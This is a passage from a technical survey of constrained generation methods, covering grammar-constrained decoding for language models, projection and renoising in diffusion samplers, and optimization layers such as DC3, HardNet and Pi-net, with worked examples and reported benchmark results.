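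To train the small model, Özgü and colleagues generate 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar. They run the parser over each text and label every step according to whether the whole text is valid. They try both a neural network with two small layers and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

The neural network brought Mistral 7B closer to the target than masking did on 11 of 14 grammars for bit-string programs. Its KL divergence was up to 113 times lower than masking's, with a median of 7 times. The logistic regression did better than masking on 12 of the grammars. It was also faster, taking 2.52 seconds per text compared with 2.97, because masking tended to produce longer texts. ASAp took 16.62 seconds and had a higher divergence than the neural network on every grammar, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples, long before it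 could be expected to converge.

There is little evidence beyond these grammars. On four SQL queries, both models did better than masking on three and worse on the fourth. A version that used only the next token, without the parser's state, had a divergence of 1.986 on one query, compared with 0.082 for masking.

The design also gives the same estimate to any two texts that leave the parser in the same state, even if the model would continue them very differently. Training needs some valid examples, but if only one text in ten million is valid, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. Masking can distort the distribution most when valid texts are this rare.

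### GrammarRL: retraining the model for the grammar

The conditional target keeps the model's own preferences among valid texts, including bad ones. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, set out to change those preferences. Their method, published in September 2026, trains the model to give better answers when a particular grammar is in force, and it needs no correct answers to learn from:

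1. For each input, generate three texts by masked decoding, and add a fourth found by beam search, which follows several promising texts at once and keeps the most probable.
2. Score each text with a frozen copy of the original model. One score measures how likely the text is given the input, and the other how well the model can reconstruct the input from the text.
3. Compare each text's combined score with the average of the other three. Adjust the trained model to make texts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

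The second score is included because the first alone tends to reward vague texts that would suit almost any input. After training, the model generates one text by masked decoding, always taking the most probable allowed token, so generation takes no more computation than masking does.

Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language symbols, classifying research abstracts, and finding names in news text. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with masking the untrained models. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 61.1 to 75.4 on translation. It improved from 75.2 to 78.7 on finding names, but beam search with the untrained model scored 85.7 on that task.

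The smallest model was also tested with importance sampling, which corrects masking's bias by reweighting complete texts. This version used ten samples and included the reconstruction score in the weights. On translation it scored 30.2, below plain masking at 33.9 and far below GrammarRL at 55.4. On classifying abstracts it scored higher, 44.2 against 40.0. So retraining can help a great deal where reweighting doesn't, but not on every task.

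The method requires retraining whenever the grammar changes, which rules it out for agents that receive a new set of tools with each request. Tuccio and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so their margins of error don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Which methods are exact?

A method is exact per sample if the first text it returns follows the conditional target distribution. Methods that are exact only in the limit leave some distortion after any finite amount of work, and users usually can't measure how much. However, these methods always have a valid text to return if generation finishes, whereas a method that is exact per sample may use up its budget and return nothing.

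| Method | Exactness | What reduces the remaining distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reject-and-resample, adaptive rejection sampling, CARS | Exact per sample | None remains |
| ASAp | Exact in the limit | More earlier samples from the same prompt |
| MCMC | Exact in the limit | More steps per text |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, including AWRS and surrogate-guided versions | Exact in the limit | More particles |
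| Approximately Aligned Decoding | Approximate | Going back further after an error, as full resampling does |
| Surrogate without particles, parser-based correction | Approximate | Better estimates of future validity |
| GrammarRL | Aims at a different distribution | Does not apply |

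## What does projection do to samples from a diffusion model?

Projection replaces a point x by the nearest point of the feasible set:

P_C(x) = the point y in C that minimizes ‖y − x‖².

Projection leaves a feasible point where it is and moves an infeasible one to the nearest point on the edge of the feasible set C. The result meets the constraint if the solver finds that nearest point. But projection ignores probability, so it can greatly distort the distribution of samples.

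### One projection at the end

Suppose a model generates a number from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the number must be at least 1. The acceptance rate Z is 0.159. Reject-and-resample keeps the part of the distribution above 1 and rescales it, which gives a truncated normal distribution. Projection changes every number below 1 to exactly 1.

| | Projection | Reject-and-resample |
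|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly 1 | 84% | 0 |
| Mean | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Probability of more than 2 | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Average draws from the model | 1 | 6.3 |

If the numbers were simulated losses in a bank's stress test, projection would make losses above 2 appear one-sixth as often as they should.

The total variation distance between the projected distribution and the conditional target is 1 − Z = 0.84. Projection leaves the feasible fraction Z of samples in place and moves the rest to the boundary of C, where the conditional target has no probability. The same formula holds whenever the model has a probability density and the boundary of C has zero volume. For masked decoding, 1 − Z is only an upper bound on this distance.

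Total variation does not measure how far projection moves a sample. If a planned path cuts a millimetre into a safety margin, moving it out by that millimetre is a good repair. But larger moves can change which kind of solution the system returns. In the earlier crate example, where half of the planner's paths collide, suppose half of the colliding paths are nearer the left side and half are nearer the right. Projection then sends the robot left with probability 0.70 and right with probability 0.30, instead of the target's 0.90 and 0.10.

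When the constraint is an equation, projection can also give the other variables the wrong distribution. Suppose a model generates two numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9, and the first number must equal 2. Projection sets the first number to 2 and leaves the second alone, so the second still averages 0. In the model's distribution conditioned on the first number being 2, the second averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

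In *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints*, Aghapour, Bayraktar and Cohen (2026) analyse this bias for linear equations in general. They split a sample into the part the equations fix and the part the equations leave free. A sampler can correct the fixed part exactly at every noise level, but existing projection methods leave the free part largely to the unconstrained model. They prove that this adds little error during denoising if the two parts carry little information about each other at the noise levels involved. Their sampler starts at a medium noise level and moves the free part at random until it fits the fixed part. It did better than a strong projection method at filling in missing areas of images and at enlarging images eightfold.

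A final projection is harmless if the sampler is already close to the conditional target. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) uses a standard inequality to show that projecting onto a set never increases the total variation distance from a distribution that already lies in that set. The set in that paper is the model's whole domain, but the argument works for any feasible set. It also explains the result for the single number, where the unconstrained model was at a distance of 0.84 from the target both before and after projection.

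### Projecting at every step

Repeated projection can sample correctly where a single projection can't. Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method, moves a point by small random steps:

x ← x + γ · s(x) + √(2γ) · ε.

Here γ is the step size, ε is fresh normal noise, and s(x) is the score, the gradient of the log of the probability density. The score points towards more likely values and equals −x for a standard normal distribution. If the sampler projects after each step, a sample that lands on 1 can move up again at the next step. The share of samples at 1 therefore falls as the step size gets smaller, to about 14% at γ = 0.01 and 1.5% at γ = 0.0001.

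*Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec, 2015) proves that this method approaches the conditional target if the log of the density is concave and C is bounded and convex. The first condition rules out several separate peaks, and convexity means that C contains the straight line between any two of its points. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the dimension n, but the bound for a uniform target is about n⁷, which is too large to be of practical help for an image with thousands of pixels.

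Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, apply the same idea to diffusion models:

1. Start from pure noise at the highest noise level.
2. Update the sample by x ← P_C(x + γₜ · s(x, t) + √(2γₜ) · ε), where s(x, t) is the network's estimate of the score at noise level t.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, then move to the next lower noise level and reduce the step size.
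4. After the lowest level, return x.

Their experiments used 10 noise levels with 100 updates each, so one sample could need 1,000 projections.

The last operation is a projection, so the output is feasible whenever the solver finds a point in C. For convex sets, standard solvers do this reliably, and the guarantee holds even if the network is poor. Christopher and colleagues also prove, under convexity assumptions, that an update lands closer to C on average when it starts from a projected point than from an unprojected one, which leaves less for later projections to correct.

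This guarantee covers only feasibility, not how the samples are distributed. Christopher and colleagues describe their sampler as an optimizer that searches for points of high likelihood within C. They reason that the random part of each update fades as the noise level falls, leaving only the movement towards more likely values. But the most likely number that is at least 1 is 1. A sampler that fully succeeded would therefore return 1 every time, which is even further from the truncated normal than the result of a single projection at the end. In practice the noise keeps samples spread out, but the theory doesn't show how close they come to the conditional target.

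### Does it work for planning paths?

Christopher and colleagues tested projected diffusion on two maps with obstacles that were missing from the training data. The feasible set is not convex, because averaging a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can give a path through it. They compared the method with an existing diffusion planner that received the obstacle positions as input. They also used that planner's path as the starting point for an optimization solver.

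| Method | Feasible, map 1 | Feasible, map 2 | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner | 77.1% | 53.3% | 0.56 s |
| Diffusion planner, then solver | 77.1% | 53.3% | 106 s |
| Projected diffusion | 100% | 100% | 383 s |

Running the solver at the end did not change the success rate, and Christopher and colleagues say the same of a single projection at the last step. The result of an exact projection is feasible by definition, so the solver must have got stuck. Repairing a path that cuts through several obstacles may require moving part of it to the other side of one of them, and small changes in that direction can make the collisions worse at first. Projecting throughout sampling corrects the path before its overall shape is settled, and each solve can start from the previous solution.

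The 100% success rate is impressive, but the method is slow. In 383 seconds, the ordinary planner could produce about 680 paths. At its average success rates, reject-and-resample would need fewer than two draws, or about a second. The true average number of draws is probably higher, because success rates varied widely (standard deviations of 29 and 36 percentage points) and failures may cluster on hard problems. Even so, a problem with a 1% acceptance rate would take only 56 seconds on average. Christopher and colleagues note that they had not optimized their code, which ran these projections on two processor cores. On these maps, though, resampling looks better unless the planner almost never finds a path.

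Projected diffusion has a clearer advantage when the projection is quick to compute and the rule is exact. In another experiment, the model generated microscope images of a material with a prescribed porosity, measured by the number of dark pixels. The projection changed the pixels closest to the brightness threshold until the count was right. Correcting the image only once, at the end, visibly lowered its quality. Projecting throughout generation gave the exact porosity with about the same quality as an ordinary conditional model, but took 27 seconds per image instead of 19.

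### Harder obstacles

Later tests of projected diffusion on planning problems were less favourable. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) used a diffusion planner to steer a ball through a maze with obstacles added after training. They ran each method 100 times on each of two versions of the maze.

| Method | Success, broad maze | Success, narrow maze | Time, broad | Time, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
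| Planner without constraints | 0% | 0% | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Projected diffusion | 22% | 78% | 46 s | 113 s |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 18 s | 98 s |

Projected diffusion had a task score of only 0.16 in the narrow maze, compared with 1.62 for DiRecT. This suggests that many of projected diffusion's safe runs made little progress towards the target. Plain resampling would not help here, because the unconstrained planner never succeeded.

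*Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the standard method fails even on simple problems with several robots, because the solver can't handle so many non-convex collision constraints at once. The paper keeps the repeated projections but computes them with an augmented Lagrangian method, which turns the collision constraints into penalties and adjusts those penalties as the solver runs.

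Even with a perfect solver, projection onto a non-convex set can cause a problem that *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* describes as trapping. A path that starts on the left of the crate and moves by small random steps never reaches the right-hand side, because the projection pushes it back to the left each time it enters the crate. The paper's remedy is to keep two copies of the sample, one that moves freely and one that always stays in C. A coupling term pulls them together, and a third variable adds up the gap between them to correct any lasting difference. The free copy can pass through the crate and pull the feasible copy after it. The sampler returns the feasible copy.

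### Why noisy samples should be free to break the rule

Giaretta and colleagues argue that projected diffusion goes wrong by imposing the constraint on half-noisy samples, when the rule applies only to the finished path. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe give this objection a precise form. If you draw a clean sample from the conditional target and add noise of level t, the result follows a distribution that they call the constrained marginal:

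pₜ(xₜ | C) ∝ ∫ p(xₜ | x₀) · p(x₀) · 1[x₀ ∈ C] dx₀.

Here x₀ is the clean sample, xₜ is its noisy version, and ∝ means "proportional to". A sampler that correctly reverses the noising process passes through these distributions before reaching the conditional target.

Adding noise to a constrained distribution usually makes many of its points infeasible. For the number that must be at least 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the truncated normal puts 32% of the values below 1. A correct sampler would visit these values about that often at that noise level, but projected diffusion excludes them all.

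Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe then identify an ideal procedure for reaching the constrained marginal at a fixed noise level:

1. Take the noisy sample xₜ and consider all the clean samples that could lie behind it. Draw one at random from those that are feasible, in proportion to their probabilities.
2. Add fresh noise of level t to this clean sample, which gives a new xₜ.
3. Repeat.

Repeating these steps provably converges to the constrained marginal from any starting point. If xₜ already follows that distribution, step 1 gives an exact sample from the conditional target, and step 2 turns that into a sample from the constrained marginal. The added noise can move the sample anywhere, so the sample can't get trapped.

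The proof assumes that C has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which is not true when C is an exact equation on continuous data. Step 1 is the larger practical difficulty, because nobody knows how to draw from the feasible clean samples of a real model.

The Predict-Project-Renoise algorithm replaces the random draw with a single estimate. At each noise level, it takes an ordinary denoising step. An optimizer then adjusts the noisy sample until the network's clean estimate satisfies the rule, and the algorithm adds fresh noise to that estimate. It repeats the adjustment and renoising several times before moving to the next level.

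The single-number example shows what the replacement leaves out. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the noisy value is 0. The ideal procedure would draw clean values of at least 1, with an average of 1.32, whereas an optimizer that stops as soon as it meets the rule always gives exactly 1. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, who leave inequalities such as this one to future work, prove an error bound with two parts. The first part shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions, but the second remains however long the sampler runs and is small only if a single feasible clean sample is much more likely than the rest.

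### Three places to project

A sampler can apply the projection in different places:

| What the optimizer changes | Where it checks the rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The noisy sample | On the noisy sample | The rule may mean nothing for noisy data |
| The clean estimate | On the clean estimate | The result can stop resembling real data |
| The noisy sample | On the clean estimate that the network computes from it | Needs a differentiable rule and gradients through the network |

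Projected diffusion projects only the noisy sample. DiRecT replaces the clean estimate with a nearby feasible path, then shifts the noisy sample by a matching amount. *SF-Flow* (2026) does something similar for flow matching, but also projects once more at the end, because steps taken after a correction can violate the constraint again.

Changing the clean estimate directly can damage it. When Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe tried this on simulated waves, the corrected parts no longer joined smoothly to the rest. Predict-Project-Renoise uses the arrangement in the table's last row, where the network computes the final estimate. Because the network has learned to produce smooth waves, a correction at one point also adjusts the points around it.

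### How well does Predict-Project-Renoise work?

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe ran two main comparisons. In the simpler one, the model generates points in a plane, and each point must lie on a given curve. They used 12 random curves with each of two models. In the other, the model generates the whole history of a wave that follows the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves such as those on a flame front. The sines of the wave's heights at three moments must match those of a reference solution.

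Another test on the points measured how well the generated samples mix with reference samples from the conditional target. It linked each point to its nearest neighbours and computed the share of links that join a generated sample to a reference sample. This share is 0.5 if the distributions match.

| Method | Points: feasible | Points: mixing | Waves: feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-Project-Renoise | 79.0% | 0.375 | 82.7% |
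| Constrained posterior sampling | 31.6% | 0.373 | 0% |
| Hard data consistency | 30.3% | 0.375 | 0% |
| DiffusionPDE | Not tested | Not tested | 8.2% |
| Projected diffusion | 1.4% | 0.002 | 0.8% |

The results are strong evidence that the method helps with difficult equations, but weaker evidence against projected diffusion in general. The feasible sets here are curves in a plane, which have no area, so the figures don't carry over to rules such as avoiding an obstacle. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also ran the competing methods themselves. When they averaged the results for the waves with those for two easier rules, projected diffusion reached 56.9%, compared with 86.9% for their own method.

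In another test, the average height of the wave had to stay at zero. Predict-Project-Renoise had the smallest violations and scored 100%, while the next best method scored 75%. The perfect score was guaranteed, however, because the tolerance was set to the largest violation among Predict-Project-Renoise's own samples.

For the points in the plane, Predict-Project-Renoise has the advantage in feasibility, but its distribution is no better than that of two other methods, which have practically the same mixing score. One of them, hard data consistency, took 3.5 seconds, compared with 14.9 for Predict-Project-Renoise. Even if you check its outputs and redraw the failures, hard data consistency needs about 40% less time per feasible point. Redrawing doesn't work for the waves, because none of its samples passed.

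Predict-Project-Renoise also needs a final check, because 17% of its waves were infeasible. In a separate comparison, running the optimizer for 32 iterations instead of 8 raised feasibility from 87.2% to 95.9% but increased the time from 84 to 305 seconds. The wave sampler diverged without renoising.

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also applied the method at a much larger scale, to a weather model whose global states each have about 100 million values. They required the state at noon to match an observation. Over a day, the average of 32 simulations had a temperature error of 1.40 °C, compared with 1.54 °C for the best alternative. Generating the 32 simulations took about two hours.

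### Feasible proteins that could not exist

Projection can go badly wrong when the stated constraints leave out part of what makes a sample realistic, as a study of protein design shows. In *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) asked a diffusion model for protein backbones that fit inside a box and leave a cone-shaped space free for another molecule. These constraints are global because they concern the position of the whole structure. A realistic protein must also satisfy local constraints on the lengths and angles of its chemical bonds.

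| Method | Meets the global constraints | Realistic structure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model | 0% | 100% |
| Projected diffusion, global constraints only | 100% | 0% |
| Projected diffusion, global and local constraints | Never converged | None produced |
| New method | 100% | 97.8% |

With only the global constraints, projected diffusion crowded atoms onto the surfaces of the box and the cone. Samples piled up at 1 in the single-number example for the same reason, but here the crowding makes the output unusable. Adding the local constraints made the projection so difficult that the solver never found a solution. Christopher and Fioretto developed projected diffusion themselves, so they are unlikely to have tested it carelessly.

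The new method predicts a clean structure, moves it towards the feasible set, and adds noise again. It enforces the constraints loosely at first and exactly at the end. To make the problem easier to solve, it can also keep separate copies of the structure for the local and global constraints and gradually bring them into agreement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this design, because the method also used guidance, which on its own gave usable structures in up to 24.2% of attempts.

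In a second task, the protein had to form precise bonds with a given peptide, a short chain of amino acids. All the new method's outputs formed the bonds, but only 21.0% were also realistic. Three other methods produced no usable structure in about 93,000 attempts. The new method needed 935 minutes of computing time per usable structure, so a lab would still generate many candidates and filter them.

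In one of these tests, running the protein solver for three rounds per denoising step instead of one reduced the share of realistic structures for a particular peptide from 80% to 40.7%. Predict-Project-Renoise, by contrast, improved with more optimizer iterations. A likely reason for the difference is that its optimizer works through the network, which keeps the result close to real data, while the protein solver moves the atoms directly.

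### When there is no nearest point to compute

Projection is impossible if all you have is a checker that returns yes or no. The alternative is to guide denoising with h, the probability that a noisy sample will end up valid, which is the diffusion counterpart of future validity. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* trains a small network to estimate h, using examples that a checker labelled before noise was added.

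Guidance saves more computation when the acceptance rate is lower. Compared with reject-and-resample, it cut the computation per feasible sample by a factor of 3.0 at an acceptance rate of 30.8%, and by a factor of more than 50 at 1.7%. For a rule about the properties of small molecules, guidance raised the share of samples that passed from 54.3% to 96.8%, so a final check is still needed to catch the other 3.2%. At a 54.3% pass rate, however, plain resampling needs fewer than two draws on average, so guidance is worth the extra training mainly for rules that the model's samples rarely satisfy.

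### Training the model inside the feasible set

Developers who know the rule before training can build it into the noising process. In reflected diffusion, as Liang and colleagues describe it, the random motion that adds noise bounces off the boundary of C. The noisy samples therefore never leave C, and the network learns to reverse this process.

Mirror diffusion instead uses a reversible function to map the interior of C onto a space without boundaries. For the number that must exceed 1, it could be y = log(x − 1). An ordinary diffusion model learns to generate y, and the program converts the result back with x = 1 + eʸ, which is always above 1. Samples don't pile up at the boundary, because the model learns the distribution of feasible data directly.

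Both methods need a constraint set with a convenient shape. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto point out that mirror diffusion handles only common convex sets, so it would not have worked for their obstacle maps. The constraint also has to stay the same after training. If someone puts a new crate in the robot's way, the developer has to retrain the model, while a projection method only needs the crate's position.

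## What does an optimization layer inside the network add?

An optimization layer makes the constraint correction part of the network, so training can adjust the earlier layers to it. When a sampler projects a finished output instead, training doesn't account for the correction. The layer uses values from the earlier layers to set up a constrained optimization problem and outputs the solution, which is always feasible if the solver works.

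Many of these networks map an input, such as the start and end points of a journey, to one good plan rather than generating random samples, so they have no conditional target to match. Researchers judge the plan by how close it comes to the best feasible one. Networks that use these layers to generate synthetic tables and images do produce random samples, so distortion matters for them.

### How a gradient passes through a solver

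Training the earlier layers requires computing how the solution changes when their outputs change slightly. Unrolling can do this by differentiating through every step the solver took, but it can take a lot of memory and time.

*OptNet* (2017) uses implicit differentiation for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The solution satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system that relates small changes in the input to small changes in the solution. As *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) explains, implicit differentiation uses only the conditions that hold at the solution, whereas unrolling differentiates through the solver's steps.

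Take a layer that projects two numbers onto the line where they sum to 1. It minimizes ½‖y − x‖² subject to y₁ + y₂ = 1, and its KKT conditions are

y₁ − x₁ + λ = 0, y₂ − x₂ + λ = 0, y₁ + y₂ = 1,

where λ measures how strongly the constraint pulls on the solution. For the input (0.9, 0.5), λ is 0.2 and the output is (0.7, 0.3). Differentiating the three equations and eliminating λ gives

dy₁ = (dx₁ − dx₂)/2, dy₂ = (dx₂ − dx₁)/2.

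If the training loss has gradient (g₁, g₂) at the output, its gradient at the input is therefore ((g₁ − g₂)/2, (g₂ − g₁)/2). The part along (1, 1) vanishes. Raising both inputs by 0.1, to (1.0, 0.6), still gives (0.7, 0.3), so the loss does not depend on the inputs' total. This does no harm, because the layer fixes the outputs' total anyway. The part along (1, −1), which determines how the two outputs share that total, passes through unchanged.

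An inequality constraint can block the gradient that the network learns from. Suppose a number must be at least 1, the right answer is 1.5 and the network predicts 0.3. The layer raises the prediction to 1, and it would still output 1 if the prediction changed slightly, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from this example. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) warns of the same problem. Training can often continue, because other examples may still give a gradient and all examples share the network's weights.

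### Does it help to train with the layer?

A developer can also attach the layer to a trained network, which gives the same guarantee without retraining. The reason to train with it is to get better outputs.

*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin et al., 2025) gives two examples of what can go wrong when a network is trained without the constraint and its outputs are projected afterwards. In the first, the objective has no minimum without the constraint, so the network's outputs grow without limit during training. In the second, the output y must be at most x. The best output overall is x + 2, but the best feasible output is x − 2, so the objective must have a local minimum at each. A network trained without the constraint learns x + 2, and projection then moves this to x, between the two minima.

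Training with the layer can find x − 2, but only when it starts from proposals below x. The layer outputs x for every proposal above x, so the gradient there is zero.

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested both arrangements on five generators of synthetic tables. One of their rules was that a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level can't be below the lowest. To measure usefulness, they trained classifiers on synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. They also trained classifiers to tell synthetic rows from real ones. Both measures use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases found with the share of correct alarms. Averaged over the five generators, the scores were:

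| | Rows that break a rule | Usefulness (higher is better) | Detectability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 3% to 100% | 0.430 | 0.910 |
| Layer attached afterwards | 0% | 0.429 | 0.906 |
| Trained with the layer | 0% | 0.458 | 0.900 |

Attaching the layer after training removed every violation and left usefulness almost unchanged. Training with the layer raised usefulness by 2.8 points, but most of this gain came from the two weakest generators, which improved by 6.5 and 4.5 points. A third generator, CTGAN, didn't improve. Classifiers could still easily detect the synthetic rows in all three conditions, so obeying the rules made the data only slightly more realistic.

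### DC3, HardNet and Pi-net

These three methods differ in how they reach a feasible point. Suppose the two numbers must still sum to 1, and the first must also be at most 0.8.

*DC3* (2021) has the network output only some of the variables. A completion step calculates the rest from the equations, and a correction step reduces any violated inequalities by gradient descent, adjusting the completed variables to match. If the network outputs 0.9 for the first number, completion sets the second to 0.1, and the first is 0.1 over its limit. Under the correction formula in *SOMTP* (2024), with a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining excess. This leaves 0.08 after one step and about 0.01 after ten, but the excess never reaches zero.

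Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, replace the loop with a formula. It covers linear rules of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u may depend on the network's input:

y = x + A⁺ [max(l − Ax, 0) − max(Ax − u, 0)].

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which converts the required change in Ax into a change in x. The formula moves the value of each broken rule exactly to its limit and leaves the other rules' values unchanged. For the input (0.9, 0.5) it gives (0.8, 0.2), which is feasible, but the nearest feasible point is (0.7, 0.3).

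The rules must be compatible, and the rows of A must be independent, so there can be at most as many two-sided rules as outputs. Min and Azizan prove that if a class of networks can approximate every continuous function, then with the layer added it can still approximate every continuous function that obeys the rules. *CAffNet* (2026) generalizes the formula.

Pi-net, the method of Grontas and colleagues, finds the point in a convex set nearest to the network's output. Its solver splits the constraints into equations and simpler inequalities, and alternates between projecting onto the two. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as 50, and always returns a point that satisfies the equations. The inequalities hold only approximately, but the error shrinks with more rounds. To compute the gradient, Pi-net applies implicit differentiation to the condition that another round would change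 nothing.

All three have been through the same kind of test, a family of problems with 100 variables, 50 equations, 50 inequalities and an objective with many valleys. In Min and Azizan's runs, HardNet's objective value was 1.3% worse than a conventional solver's and DC3's was 12% worse, with no measurable violations by either. Grontas and colleagues also tried problems ten times as large. Their median times were:

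| Method | One problem, 100 variables | 1,024 problems, 100 variables | One problem, 1,000 variables | 1,024 problems, 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |
| General-purpose layer (JAXopt) | 13 ms | 0.14 s | 58 ms | 19 s |
| Pi-net | 5.6 ms | 0.013 s | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |
| DC3 | 1.9 ms | 0.002 s | 1.6 ms | 0.025 s |

DC3 was the fastest, but on the large problems its constraint violations were too large and its objective values too poor for practical use. Pi-net solved the vast majority of problems to within 5% of the best objective value, with no constraint violated by more than 0.001.

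The solver's times are long partly because the objective is difficult. With a convex objective and 100 variables, a solver that reused its preparation took 0.6 milliseconds per problem, while Pi-net took 5.5. A layer therefore saves time mainly on large batches, large problems and difficult objectives, and the network must first be trained.

### Layers for synthetic tables

The layer that Stoian and colleagues built accepts any set of linear inequalities between columns that can all hold at once. It goes through each row one column at a time, in an order the user chooses, and moves each value into the range that the inequalities allow given the earlier columns.

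The layer must also avoid choosing an early value that leaves a later column with no permitted value. Before training, a program therefore combines the rules to derive extra ones. Suppose column 1 must be at least as large as column 2, and column 2 must exceed 5. Then column 1 must also exceed 5. With a margin of 0.1, the layer changes the row (3, 3) to (5.1, 5.1). Without the derived rule, column 1 would stay at 3, and no value of column 2 would satisfy both original rules. Masked decoding similarly tests whether each choice leaves a permitted way to continue.

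In nearly all of the tests, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds per thousand rows. The number of derived rules can grow exponentially when many rules share the same columns, but this didn't happen with the tested sets of up to 31 rules.

Linear inequalities alone can't express an "or", such as "pass the crate on the left or on the right". *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extends the layer to any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For example, if two columns sum to more than 10, the difference between two others must be below 5 (*A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, 2025). With such constraints, the feasible set can consist of separate pieces.

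If a crate fills the space from 3 to 7, the extended layer moves a proposal of 4.5 down to 3 and one of 5.5 up to 7. For proposals between 3 and 7, the output is constant except for a jump at 5, so the gradient can't indicate which side would be better.

The extended layer raised F1 scores by up to 21.4%, though typical gains were smaller. Without the layer, more than half the rows broke a rule in 13 of 25 combinations of generator and dataset, including five where every row did.

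Stoian and Giunchiglia argue that discarding bad rows isn't feasible at high violation rates. This is right when nearly every row fails, but these generators are fast. In the 2024 study, 99.9% of CTGAN's rows for a medical dataset broke a rule, and it generated a thousand rows in 0.26 seconds. Getting a thousand valid rows by rejecting and resampling would therefore take about a million draws, or roughly four minutes. It would also sample exactly from the model's distribution conditional on the rules being satisfied, which the layer doesn't do.

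### When the layer can keep the conditional target

The layers above change a sample without considering how likely the result is. Li and colleagues instead change the distribution before drawing from it. Their network outputs the mean and covariance matrix Σ of a Gaussian distribution. If the rule is a set of linear equations Ax = k, the Gaussian restricted to the solutions is again a Gaussian, whose mean and covariance have exact formulas. Drawing from it is equivalent to drawing x from the original Gaussian and correcting it by

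y = x + ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(k − Ax).

The correction is largest for the numbers to which the network assigns the highest variance. Suppose the two numbers that must sum to 1 are independent, with means of 0.9 and 0.5 and variances of 0.03 and 0.01. Their means exceed the required total by 0.4. The formula subtracts three quarters of this excess from the first mean and one quarter from the second, giving conditional means of 0.6 and 0.4. Projection subtracts 0.2 from each, giving means of 0.7 and 0.3. It also gives the first number a variance of 0.01 instead of the correct 0.0075. If the two variances were equal, projection would sample exactly from the conditional target.

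Li and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which generate images from a random code, on handwritten digits adjusted to have the same total brightness. Without a constraint, about 30% of the basic model's reconstructed images broke the brightness rule. Conditioning the Gaussian removed all violations, slightly improved the log-likelihood of test images from −22.4 to −21.5, and slowed training by less than 10%. The tabular layer also removed all violations but lowered the log-likelihood to −34.5.

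The methods also differed in how accurately they predicted the electric charges of atoms, which had to sum to zero. The average error was 0.0245 with the conditioned Gaussian, 0.0260 with projection and 0.327 with the tabular layer. The tabular layer probably did badly because it processes values in order. With a single equation, it applies the whole correction to the last value, so it would change the (0.9, 0.5) above to (0.9, 0.1).

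Sampling is exact only for the Gaussian the formula is applied to. A diffusion model draws from a long series of Gaussians. Conditioning only the last one guarantees that the final image meets the rule, but it doesn't make the earlier steps favour noisy images that are likely to end up meeting it. Some distortion therefore usually remains, as it does in masked decoding, which chooses each token without considering how likely the rest of the output is to be valid.

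On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the violations disappeared and the images still improved slightly. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 4.17 to 3.81 (lower is better). With a faster sampler, conditioning four steps near the start but not the last step left 99.99% of images in violation of the constraints.

The method doesn't extend directly to inequalities, because a Gaussian cut off at a limit is no longer a Gaussian.

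### How the layers compare

In this table, "exact" means correct up to rounding error. The times come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Layer | Rules | Feasibility | Time | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | Equations and inequalities, including nonlinear ones | Inequalities not guaranteed | 1.9 ms per problem | Objective 12% worse than a solver's |
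| HardNet | Linear, with independent rows; may vary with the input | Exact | 6.7 ms for a test set on which DC3 took 9.6 ms | Objective 1.3% worse than a solver's |
| Pi-net | Convex; may vary with the input | Equations exact, inequalities to a tolerance | 5.6 ms per problem | Most objectives within 5% of a solver's |
| Tabular layer (2024) | Linear inequalities | Exact | Usually at most 0.03 s extra per 1,000 rows | Usefulness up 2.8 points on average |
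| Tabular layer with "or" (2025) | Any logical combination of linear inequalities | Exact | One pass, with no iterative solver | F1 up by as much as 21.4% |
| Conditioned Gaussian | Linear equations | Exact | Training less than 10% slower | Log-likelihood slightly better than without a constraint |

### Drawbacks

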